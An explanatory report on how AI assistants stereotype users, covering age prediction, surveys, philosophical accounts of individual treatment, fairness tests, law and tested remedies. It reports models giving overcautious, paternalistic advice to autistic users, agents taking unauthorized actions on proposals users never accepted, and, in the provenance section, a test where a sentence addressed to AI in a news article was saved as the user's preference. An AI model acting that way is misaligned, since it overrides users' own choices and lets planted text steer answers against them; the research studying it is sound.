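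Probability theory gives some support to this policy. A stated date of birth is weaker evidence than most statements about oneself, because a teenager who wants unrestricted access has a reason to lie. The two errors are also not equally harmful. If failing to protect a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the system should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Nine out of ten people just above that threshold would be adults. The factor of nine is invented, but the example shows that a cautious system can misclassify many adults even if its probabilities are accurate. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge whether its own probabilities are accurate.

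Adults can appeal by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Some of the users TechRadar quotes objected to these checks, and one threatened to cancel their subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. OpenAI promised in January that misclassified users would always have a quick way to restore full access. The help page now says that adults can appeal at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version, but it tells people in other situations to check whether their account offers verification. Once Persona confirms that someone is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age.

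## Surveys, interviews and the question of fairness

Researchers have to ask users what they want, because account records can show that ChatGPT suggested Italian food to nearly everyone, but not which users minded. Some users want an assistant to consider the groups they belong to, others object, and many want this only for some questions.

### What users want from personalization

Alongside their field study, Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,200 Americans, split equally among the same four groups. The researchers wrote 60 questions that someone might ask a chatbot, most drawn from OpenAI's list of actual uses, and showed each participant 20 at random. For each question, participants said whether they would want a personalized answer and, if so, whether the chatbot should base it on their race, gender, age or something else, such as their job.

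Participants most often wanted personalized answers about what to make for dinner (66%) and how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%). They wanted personalization least often for two questions about computer code (21%). Relatively few wanted the chatbot to consider their demographic group. Black respondents wanted answers based on race for 16.7% of questions, and White respondents for 11.1%. Women wanted answers based on gender for 23.0% of questions, and men for 19.9%.

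These differences are statistically significant but small. For about five questions in six, even Black respondents did not want the chatbot to use their race. An assistant that concluded from this survey that "Black users want race-based answers" would be adopting another stereotype.

The groups differed more in what worried them. Participants rated two worries from 0 to 10.

| Respondents | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
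|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

White respondents and men worried more about generic answers than about stereotyped ones, while Black respondents and women worried about both to a similar degree. These ratings don't measure how often people actually received such answers. The same researchers found few differences by race in what chatbots recommended, so some of the worry may come from people's experience elsewhere.

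Users' settings would not reveal this difference. More than half of each group said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalization, such as memory, and the rates were similar across groups. People's choices may also change with experience. After looking at ChatGPT's notes about them, 91% of participants in the field study said they would keep using memory. By the end, after seeing a series of personalized answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. Some of the others may have wanted their old settings back, since the researchers had told everyone to turn personalization on.

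No simple rule would satisfy everyone. The survey asked people to write instructions for when a chatbot should personalize, and 22% told it not to do so for work, while 9% told it to personalize only for work.

### The personalization double bind

Black users and women face what Wang and colleagues call a personalization double bind. These users risk stereotyped answers if they turn personalization on and get generic answers designed for someone else if they turn it off.

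The idea of a double bind comes from moral philosophy. Hirji (2021), in *Oppressive Double Binds*, builds on Marilyn Frye's work and describes choices in which members of an oppressed group contribute to their own oppression whatever they do. One example is an untenured professor who is the only woman and the only person of colour in her philosophy department. Students from underrepresented groups often ask her for support. If she gives it, she loses research time and is less likely to succeed in a profession with few people like her. If she refuses, the students lose her help and the profession stays as it is.

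A double bind in this sense requires more than two bad options. Hirji contrasts the professor with a White politician who would lose votes by defending asylum seekers. The politician has to choose between his career and a moral cause. The professor's success, unlike his, is part of the change she wants, so either choice sets back something she is trying to achieve.

The chatbot case fits this definition only partly. It would fit fully only if turning personalization off also helped keep chatbots unsuited to the user's group. That could happen if companies learn what people want mainly from users who share their data, but Wang and colleagues did not test this idea and say it needs more investigation.

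The double bind also differs from the problem of atypical users. A White man with unusual tastes also has to choose between generic answers and guesses, but for him this is an ordinary dilemma. A Black woman whose tastes are unusual for Black women is worse off than the double bind suggests. Generic answers suit the typical user and group-based answers suit the typical Black woman, so neither suits her, and she needs the assistant to use what she has said about herself.

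### Autistic users on cautious advice

Wohn and colleagues asked 11 autistic American adults, aged 22 to 65, about the cautious advice their audit had found. The interviewer was also autistic and told them so. The participants looked at charts of how disclosing autism had changed the models' advice. Each chart came with a model's written reason for one of its decisions. The participants then compared full answers to the same request with and without the disclosure.

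Participants disagreed about the models' caution. One welcomed it because they did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another objected, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." When a model discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, one participant was furious, while another thought the advice made some sense. The same person could find caution helpful in one situation and paternalistic in another.

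Several participants became more favourable once they saw the models' reasons. One had assumed from a chart that the model was being condescending. After reading that it had considered the autistic person's comfort, she said she had "jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality".

This change is hard to interpret because an explanation can reveal a good reason for advice or make poor advice sound considerate. Models do not reliably report what influenced them, as their denials of using race showed, and the advice itself did not change when participants read the reasons for it.

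Some of the harshest criticism came from two people who never used chatbots, while the participants who defended the caution used them at least a few times a week. With only 11 participants, this could be a coincidence. But regular users may be people who already like the advice they get, in which case surveys of them would miss some of the strongest objections.

Most participants would still tell an assistant about their autism when asking for advice about other people. Several preferred to describe relevant traits, such as being logical or struggling in social situations. Describing traits gives the assistant better evidence about the individual, but it may not make the advice less cautious. In the audit, stating a stereotyped trait or its opposite changed the models' advice more reliably than disclosing autism did.

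### Users whose stated needs the assistant ignored

Interviews can also uncover cases that audits do not test. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled American adults who used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, or had cut back on using them. Five said an assistant had ignored a physical limitation they had disclosed to it, usually by assuming they had a non-disabled body.

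One participant uses a power wheelchair and had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy while planning a diet. When they later said they felt unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. If it still had the earlier information, it assumed by default that the participant was a typical user, and its suggestion meets all three conditions for stereotyping.

Some of the five cases are clearer than others. In the strongest, the user had described a wheelchair and an eye tracker in the assistant's standing instructions, but the assistant still sometimes suggested things the user could not do. Another participant had named a condition that prevents them from standing, and the assistant warned them not to stand up too quickly. A diagnosis is a weaker signal than a plain "I can't stand", because people with the same condition differ in what they can do. In the fifth case,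 a smart speaker described television visually to a blind user. The user said it could not remember that they were blind, so it was probably guessing without that information.

An assistant can also rely too heavily on what a user has said, as models did in the memory tests. The participant with muscular dystrophy once mentioned that their caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water in the evening, it adds that a caregiver should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver is there, and the participant has given up correcting it.

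Most participants found these errors more annoying than hurtful. An exception was a writer with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, who asked ChatGPT what jobs would suit someone with their needs. It told them, in effect, to get better at handling criticism. Four of the 12 participants reported no failures related to their disability. Taheri and colleagues intend these counts to show the range of experiences, not how common each one is. The cases are based on what participants remembered.

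Other interviews provide less direct evidence. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people, nine of them non-binary or transgender. One participant had an androgynous name and said that ChatGPT kept replacing it with women's names. Most of the discussion, however, was about stories that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in February 2024 about fictional men, women and non-binary people. Some non-binary participants objected that the stories reduced non-binary characters to their struggles with gender, which is a criticism of how an old model portrayed a group rather than how it treated a user.

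A blind participant quoted in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) asked ChatGPT what it knew about blind people. The participant said it repeated myths, such as that blind people's other senses are stronger, and did not acknowledge the mistake when corrected. This is a single recollection, and the myths were about blind people as a group, not the participant individually. But if a model does not accept a blind person's correction about blind people, that person has reason to doubt that it would accept a correction about themselves.

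### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating people unequally because of their group, as a chatbot would if it suggested poorer neighbourhoods to a user because she was a woman. Indirect discrimination occurs when treating everyone the same puts one group at a disadvantage. Suggesting Italian food to all users could be an example if it suited some groups much less than others. Wang and colleagues use these terms to restate the double bind: personalization exposes Black users and women to direct discrimination, and generic answers expose them to indirect discrimination. Some philosophers would use the word "discrimination" only for the direct kind.

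Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, argues that people can wrongfully discriminate against others in thought, even if they keep their views to themselves. If the same were true of assistants, a stereotype that a probe detected inside a model could be wrongful discrimination even if it never affected an answer. But it is doubtful that a pattern of activity in a model amounts to a view of someone in the relevant sense. The case for harm is much stronger when the assumption changes what the user gets.

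Neither concept covers every atypical user. Suppose a White man has told his assistant that he is tired of Italian food and wants Ethiopian, and it suggests Italian again. His group is not at a disadvantage, and the assistant did not treat him worse because of his race or gender. He can still reasonably complain that it did not treat him as an individual.

### What it means to treat someone as an individual

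Philosophers disagree about what this complaint means and whether it is a good one. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) begins with a 1965 protest against Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia. Its managers had told employees not to serve troublemakers, and employees refused anyone who looked queer. The protesters' leaflet asked that people be judged by their behavior.

Critics reply that all inference about people relies on generalizations. Richard Arneson and Frederick Schauer doubt that using sound statistics about a group is wrong in itself, and Michael Levin goes further, denying that any principle of individual treatment is acceptable. Beeghly agrees that judging people by their group is often harmless. A lost five-year-old who expects help from someone in a uniform is relying on a stereotype but does nothing wrong.

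The reply applies even to evidence about the individual. In the worked example, a remark was evidence for B only because people who want B make such remarks more often. That is also a generalization about a group, so an assistant that refused to generalize could learn nothing from what its user said.

A defensible principle therefore has to allow generalization. Beeghly discusses two attempts. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes that we treat someone as an individual if we treat them in light of all the relevant information, statistical or not, that is reasonably available to us. On Benjamin Eidelson's account, we must give reasonable weight to available evidence of how the person has used their autonomy to shape their life, and we must not judge their choices in a way that disparages their ability to choose. In *Treating People as Individuals*, Eidelson (2013) says explicitly that this does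 not mean giving up generalizations.

The two accounts explain different complaints. An autistic user who has built a busy social life has shaped that life through choices, so advice that ignores it fails Eidelson's first condition. Muscular dystrophy is not a choice, so Lippert-Rasmussen's account better explains what is wrong with telling a wheelchair user who has it to take a walk. That account requires using all relevant information, whether or not the information reflects a choice.

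Lippert-Rasmussen's account is also demanding for assistants. Beeghly points out that whether information is reasonably available depends on how much effort or risk it takes to get. An employee at Dewey's who stopped to get to know a queer customer might have lost his job. An assistant can consider an earlier message or ask a question with little effort or risk. But it need not bring up everything it knows, because only relevant information counts. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants asked for a place to have dinner with a friend and was annoyed when the assistant objected that it did not fit the participant's diet.

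Beeghly concludes that neither account fully explains when stereotyping is wrong. She imagines a man who grew up in a closed sect and has never had access to accurate information about gay people. He rides past the protest on a bus and thinks the protesters are degenerates. He may have used all the information available to him, but his stereotype is still wrong. Similarly, Claude Opus's remark about a user's small village was demeaning whether or not the user had given evidence against it.

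### What ignoring a contrary signal adds

Some accounts define stereotypes partly by their resistance to evidence. *Stereotypes and Stereotyping*, for example, defines them as false or misleading generalizations held in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. For Beeghly, judging someone by their group is enough to count as stereotyping. She calls a view "diachronically stubborn" if it resists change over time, and suggests that the worst stereotyping may always be stubborn. But stereotyping can wrong someone without being stubborn. An employee at Dewey's who would have changed his mind after a conversation still wronged the customers he turned away.

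Under either definition, ignorance no longer excuses an assistant that disregards a contrary signal. The half-weight reasoner in the worked example gave all 100 B-users the wrong answer, but under Lippert-Rasmussen's account, only the 64 who had said enough to show what they wanted can clearly blame it for failing to use that information.

When an assistant ignores the signal, the user has also spent effort and given up privacy for no benefit. Taheri and colleagues found that assistants did not ask about disability, so users had to work out what was relevant and then volunteer it. This takes effort, especially for people who type slowly, and it means giving private information to a company.

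People usually know more about their own bodies, tastes and plans than anyone else does. An assistant that sets aside a user's clear statement about these things treats facts about strangers as a better guide to the user than the user's own word. This is a reason to give plain statements great but not unlimited weight, since people can lie or be mistaken.

ChatGPT's age prediction shows a limit of this argument, since teenagers have a reason to lie about their age. The system may have considered all the relevant information about an adult it wrongly classifies as a minor, and so may have treated that adult as an individual in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense. The adult can still object to the restrictions, the error rate or having to prove their age with a selfie, but these objections are separate from the complaint of not being treated as an individual.

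All of these accounts describe people judging other people, and a language model may be incapable of disrespect. But the company that deploys the model is responsible for how well it uses what people say, and a user can reasonably direct the complaint to the company.

### Why equal group averages are not enough

A common fairness test compares the average quality of an assistant's answers for different groups. Suppose two groups have 100 members each. In each group, 90 people have the tastes typical of that group and ten do not. The assistant gives all members of a group the answer that suits its typical members, who rate the answer 90 out of 100. The atypical members rate it 20. The average in both groups is

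0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83.

The test finds no difference between the groups, although the gap within each is 70 points. The result would be the same even if the assistant ignored everything the 20 atypical people say about themselves.

An improvement can also make the assistant do worse on this test. Suppose the company teaches the assistant to notice contrary signals, but this works only for the first group, perhaps because the assistant understands that group's dialect better. Atypical members of the first group now rate their answers 60, which raises the group's average to 87. The other group's average is still 83. The assistant now looks less fair, although nobody gets worse answers than before and ten people get much better ones. The new gap reveals a problem, because atypical members of the second group deserve the same improvement, but undoing the change to make the averages equal again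 would help no one.

Comparing smaller groups, such as older Black women, would reveal some hidden failures but would not solve the problem, because even narrowly defined groups have atypical members. To identify those members, an auditor needs to know what each person wanted or had told the assistant, which demographic labels alone don't show.

Group averages are still useful for detecting indirect discrimination. If a default suits 90% of one group but only 70% of another, and in both groups the people it suits give a rating of 90 and the others give 20, the averages are 83 and 69. The assistant gives everyone the same answer, but it fails three times as large a share of the second group.

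### What the law covers

American law deals mainly with discrimination against protected groups. According to Wang and colleagues, the Fair Housing Act bans housing advertisements that target people by traits such as race or gender, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in advertising financial services. Online platforms adopted stricter rules for such advertisements after legal challenges, including some against Facebook.

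It is unclear whether these laws cover chatbot recommendations that nobody has paid for, and the question will matter more if companies combine them with advertising. The laws would be hard to enforce in either case, because outsiders usually cannot see why a chatbot gave a particular answer. To show that men and women were getting different recommendations, a regulator would probably need many answers from real accounts, like those in the field study.

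American law on government action and employment is stricter about generalizations than Lippert-Rasmussen or Eidelson. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and the ban on employment discrimination require treating people as individuals. This can rule out inferences from membership in a protected group even when the statistics are accurate. But these rules do not automatically cover a company whose chatbot gives advice. Unusual tastes are not a protected characteristic either, so the man who wanted Ethiopian food would have no claim under any of these laws.

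Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to see the personal data that an organization holds about them and to have inaccurate data corrected, without having to show that they belong to a disadvantaged group. The ChatGPT user who found that none of the saved notes about them were true could use these rights if the regulation covers their case.

The right to correction is harder to apply to guesses. If an assistant has saved "the user is introverted" about someone who is not, there is a record to correct. If it has saved "the user is probably introverted", the company could argue that this was a reasonable estimate when the assistant made it. And if the model infers introversion again in each chat from the user's mention of autism, there may be no saved inference to correct. The mention of autism is accurate, and the error comes from an association in the model, which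 all users share.

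## Experiments that try to correct the assumption

Nobody can delete a single association that a model learned in training, although users can ask a company to delete a false note. Researchers have therefore tried to limit the effects of such associations by changing the model's internal activity, adding a step before it answers, labelling its stored memories, or having it ask the user questions.

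A remedy that improves the average answer may do little for atypical users. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests how well models work out preferences that users only hint at in past conversations. The models were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted a common stereotype, 41.6% when it was neutral and 33.0% when it contradicted the stereotype. Apparently only one remedy, steering, has been tried specifically on users who contradict a stereotype.

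### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering pushes a model's internal activity towards a chosen picture of the user while it writes. The method comes from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to show people what a model assumed about them and let them change it. They trained the probes on conversations that a language model had written for imaginary users, conveying the users' traits largely through stereotypes. A probe trained this way may itself classify a user as a woman because of an interest in clothing design.

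Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probes from their conflict experiment, since the greetings that trained them contained no stereotypes. At several layers of the model, they changed the activity as follows:

new activity = old activity + N × the probe's weights for the chosen group

N sets the strength of the push, and they chose it separately for each model.

Steering the models towards the user's stated identity worked well. After six rounds of topics stereotyped for another group, the user's own group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The models also named that group more often in their answers. Even OLMo did, although it had often failed to retain what users said in their greetings.

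The surprisal result is the less impressive of the two, because it uses the same unfinished sentence the probes were trained on. The answers matter more to users, but an answer counted as better if it named the right group, and a man who wants advice on clothing design may not want the answer to mention his gender. As N increased, the models mentioned the user's group more often, until the answer consisted only of the group's name.

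For users who had not stated an identity, the researchers steered the models towards "no information". This made the stereotyped group less likely for some traits, as measured by surprisal, but the models generally named that group even more often when answering indirect questions. This may be because the stereotyped topics themselves were still influencing the answers.

Steering therefore helps mainly when the user has said who they are and the model has put them in the wrong group. It may not help an autistic user who enjoys parties, because the model has already put them in the right group. Pushing it further towards "autistic" might make its advice more cautious, just as stating a speaker's age increased stereotyping in the speech tests. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of ChatGPT or Gemini don't have.

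### Deciding before answering

A model may do better if it decides whether a note about the user is relevant before it starts writing. Jang, Jun and Lee tested this in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), using four open-weight models and 3,557 stored preferences, of which 2,569 did not suit the situation. For example, someone who likes jokes in a chat may not want them in a letter to the tax office.

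The models could usually identify preferences that didn't apply. Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences in one test set when its only task was to decide whether they applied. When it wrote an answer, it still used them, scoring 9.44 for unwanted use on a scale from 1 to 10. Asking for a decision and an answer in the same prompt reduced unwanted use but usually made the decisions worse. For example, the share of unsuitable preferences that Ministral 3 8B rejected fell from 84% to 19%.

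To find out why, Jang and colleagues calculated a score for each decision:

score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

The score is the logarithm of the model's odds that the preference applies. Merely telling Ministral 3 8B that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised the score by about 3 on the same test set, multiplying the odds by about 20. The scores still separated suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before. In Bayesian terms, the model still had the evidence but behaved as if its prior had shifted heavily towards using whatever information it had about the user.

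The researchers tried two corrections. One subtracts the average shift from the score before the model decides. With it, Ministral 3 8B's rate of correct rejections rose from 15% to 71% on the part of the test set not used to estimate the shift. In another test set, however, unwanted use in the answers fell by no more than 0.4 points for any model. The correction also has to be re-estimated for each model and kind of task.

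In the other correction, the model makes its decisions in a separate call and is given them when it writes. The table shows the scores for unwanted use when the model answered directly and when it decided separately. BenchPreS and RPEval are existing collections of test cases, and RPEval has one version that states the preferences and another that only implies them through earlier conversation.

| Model | BenchPreS, stated | RPEval, stated | RPEval, implied |
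|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.3 → 2.7 | 8.1 → 4.5 | 6.9 → 6.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.0 → 3.3 | 8.2 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 9.5 → 1.8 | 8.9 → 4.8 | 6.2 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.4 → 1.1 | 8.3 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 4.9 |

The models used suitable preferences about as well as before, or better, so the main drawback is the extra call. But the gains were much smaller when the preference was only implied, and most stereotyped assumptions start from something the user implied. Deciding first also doesn't help when a saved note is false. If an assistant has wrongly saved that Derek, the kindergarten teacher, likes gentle folk songs, it will correctly judge the note relevant to a playlist and then use it.

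Cahyono tested a two-stage method of answering that works even if the note is false. The model first lists one to three things the user must know, using only the question and the relevant facts, such as that the user has an attached garage. It then sees everything else in memory about the user and writes an answer that must include those points. Cahyono compared this with a one-line instruction never to leave out information that could affect the user's decision, safety, money or legal position, and to say so if details were missing. In both tests, memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. The table gives the percentage of answers that missed critical information.

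| Model | Facts only | Description and request, no remedy | One-line instruction | Two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 68 | 58 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 47 | 31 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 37 | 26 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 26 | 26 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

The instruction mostly made the models state that something was missing. Silent omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers (Gemini's rate had been 54%), but much of the missing information was still left out. The two-stage answer restored more of it in every model except Claude Haiku 5.5, where the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance. It also made the models less likely to choose for the user when the right choice depended on the user's priorities. DeepSeek chose for the user in 15% of such cases instead of 60%.

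The two-stage answer requires one extra call, and no model fully returned to its original level. It helps keep warnings and other essential information in the answer, which matters most when an assistant underestimates someone. It would not help with Derek's playlist, because death metal is not essential information.

### Recording where a belief came from

Grundy stored its reasons for each assumption about a reader, but many current memory systems store plain statements and can lose track of their source entirely. In another of Cahyono's tests, a user asked for a two-line summary of a news article that contained a sentence addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always saved the sentence as the user's own preference for short answers without warnings. Their later answers missed critical information 93% and 84% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it, so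 the error is avoidable.

Models also confuse the user with other people. In *PersonaMem-v2*, they correctly inferred the user's own preferences 42.1% of the time, but scored only 17.5% when they had to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's. A woman who often asks for gift ideas for her husband could end up with his tastes in her profile.

The obvious remedy is to label each note as something the user stated, something the assistant inferred or something nobody has confirmed. Chen and colleagues ran the closest test of this, reusing their paired scenarios in which a user either accepts or ignores an assistant's proposal. They gave models an accurate record of the proposal, with or without a label showing whether the user had accepted it.

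The labels helped some models much more than others. With labels, the share of pairs in which the model handled both versions correctly rose from 9% to 34% for Qwen3.8 Flash and from 7% to 41% for DeepSeek Flash, but stayed near zero for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Explaining how to act on the labels raised Qwen's score to 39% but lowered DeepSeek's to 37%, and it made both models worse at respecting limits that users had placed on an arrangement. Letting DeepSeek reason before acting raised its score to 73% with labels but left it at 7% without them.

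These labels were correct because the researchers supplied them. A real system has to write its own, and Chen and colleagues built one that does. It records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. Before any action with consequences, it applies fixed rules and can look up the original conversation. With the LangMem memory system, unauthorized actions fell from 44% to 8% for Qwen and from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek. Still, Qwen handled only 51% of the pairs correctly, and DeepSeek only 36%.

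Part of the benefit comes from the checks rather than the ledger. In a comparison using another memory system, MemOS, a version without the ledger but with the same rules and access to the conversation did significantly worse with DeepSeek, but not with Qwen.

The labels record whether the user agreed to a proposal, not whether a trait was stated or guessed, so the results only suggest that labelling guesses would help. Labelling them would at least keep an assistant from storing a guess as a fact, but it would be hard to decide when a user has confirmed something. In real chatbot conversations, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly, for instance by going along with them, and agents treated this much as if the user had ignored the proposal.

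An assistant could also avoid some guesses by saving less about a user's demographic group. Zhong and colleagues recommend that assistants store users' own conversations over time instead of demographic labels, but they have not shown that this makes answers fit people better.

### Asking the user and learning from corrections

In the study by Dey and colleagues, people mostly wanted an assistant to ask, check or offer options when later remarks cast doubt on a preference. Models picked such a reply from four candidates 82% of the time, but wrote one only 37% of the time.

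The models had trouble choosing what to do, as did the models that knew which preferences to ignore. When the researchers told them which kind of reply to write, they wrote it 95% of the time. General advice in the prompt helped much less. Dey and colleagues tried explaining the options, supplying the user's preference history, asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving examples and picking the best of five answers, but none of these worked consistently. Examples improved results by 4.7% for preferences that had changed but worsened them by 3.4% for settled ones, because the models became more cautious with everyone.

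Training worked better. For four small open-weight models, the researchers used a probe to predict which kind of reply a model was about to give, and rewarded the model when that kind matched what people prefer in that situation. The share of suitable replies rose from 48.0% to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after similar training without the probe. Simulated users accepted 48.0% of the replies, compared with 43.5% after the training without the probe. The method required about 24,000 turns of training data. The researchers did not break down the results by how typical the users were.

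Asking users what they want burdens B-users more than A-users. Suppose each of the 1,000 users in the worked example has one chance to make the telling remark. Eighty of the 100 B-users make it, as do 90 of the 900 A-users. An assistant that asks all 170 what they want will fail only the 20 B-users who said nothing, instead of all 100. But it will question 80% of B-users and 10% of A-users. If it saves none of the answers, the average B-user will answer eight questions over ten such chats, and the average A-user will answer one.

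Even so, B-users are better off with an assistant that asks than with one that never does, because then they would have to notice and correct each mistake themselves. That also takes effort, and people can lose patience, like the participant in Taheri and colleagues' interviews who stopped correcting the assistant's remarks about caregivers and bottle caps. None of the experiments on remedies measured how many corrections different users had to make before the assistant understood them correctly.

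A system that learned from corrections could reduce this work. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), Shen, Xia and colleagues trained small add-ons to a model, each for one style of help, such as concise answers or teaching through questions. After each reply, a critic or a simulated student reacted, and the training moved the model towards what it would have written if it had known the reaction in advance. A separate component then chose a style based on the conversation. Other models judged that the replies fitted users' preferences better than replies from a model that was only told which style to use.

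This shows that feedback can teach a model styles of help, but not that one person's correction will have a lasting effect. The model is trained before users interact with the system, and the styles come from a fixed list. In the version for single requests, the system uses the unmodified model if no style seems to fit, so a user who wants a style that isn't on the list may get the default meant for typical users.

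### Controls that users operate

Companies also let users correct the assistant themselves, but users may not know about these controls. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that it saved notes, including 55% of those whose accounts contained some. After looking at their notes, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% were unsure. The question was about privacy, so the answers don't show how many people found something false.

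Asking the assistant what it knows is an unreliable substitute. Even among users who had entered a name in its settings, ChatGPT got the name wrong in nine of the 154 cases where it gave one. Gemini gave a name for only 67 of 400 people and got 19 of them wrong. OpenAI has since added an editable summary, which should help people who open it, but assumptions that the model makes anew in each chat may never appear there.

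Written instructions have a different weakness, because people find it hard to say in advance what they want. Of the 1,200 people who wrote rules for when a chatbot should personalize, only 34 told it to always do so and seven told it never to. Many of the other rules were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". Some also conflicted with what the same people had said they wanted for particular questions.

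Wang and colleagues argue that adding more controls would demand too much of users, and that companies should change the system instead. One of their suggestions, which they did not test, is to make the default answers less centred on Western, educated and wealthy people, so that the majority shares some of the discomfort of answers that don't quite fit. In the worked example, the assistant that started from even odds made a similar trade, failing far fewer B-users and many more A-users.

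### Developers' written rules

Developers can include rules about assumptions in the documents they publish on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should try to understand the user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so someone who is tired of questions can presumably tell the model to stop asking. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can raise concerns about fairness. That is hard to achieve because chatbots' accounts of themselves are unreliable.

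Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement than on rules. Most of it sets out considerations for Claude, Anthropic's model, to weigh in each situation, and Anthropic hopes Claude will understand them well enough to work out any rules it needs. This could suit atypical users, since no list of rules can anticipate every unusual person. But outsiders can more easily check whether a model follows a specific rule, such as never suggesting a walk to someone who has said they can't stand, than whether it uses good judgement.

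Behavioural tests suggest that both companies' models still act on old information too readily. In the study by Dey and colleagues, even GPT-5.4, which did best, failed to ask, check or offer options in 38% of the cases where the user's preference had become uncertain. When the preference had changed, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one of the eight models that asked more often (36%) than it acted on the old preference (34%).
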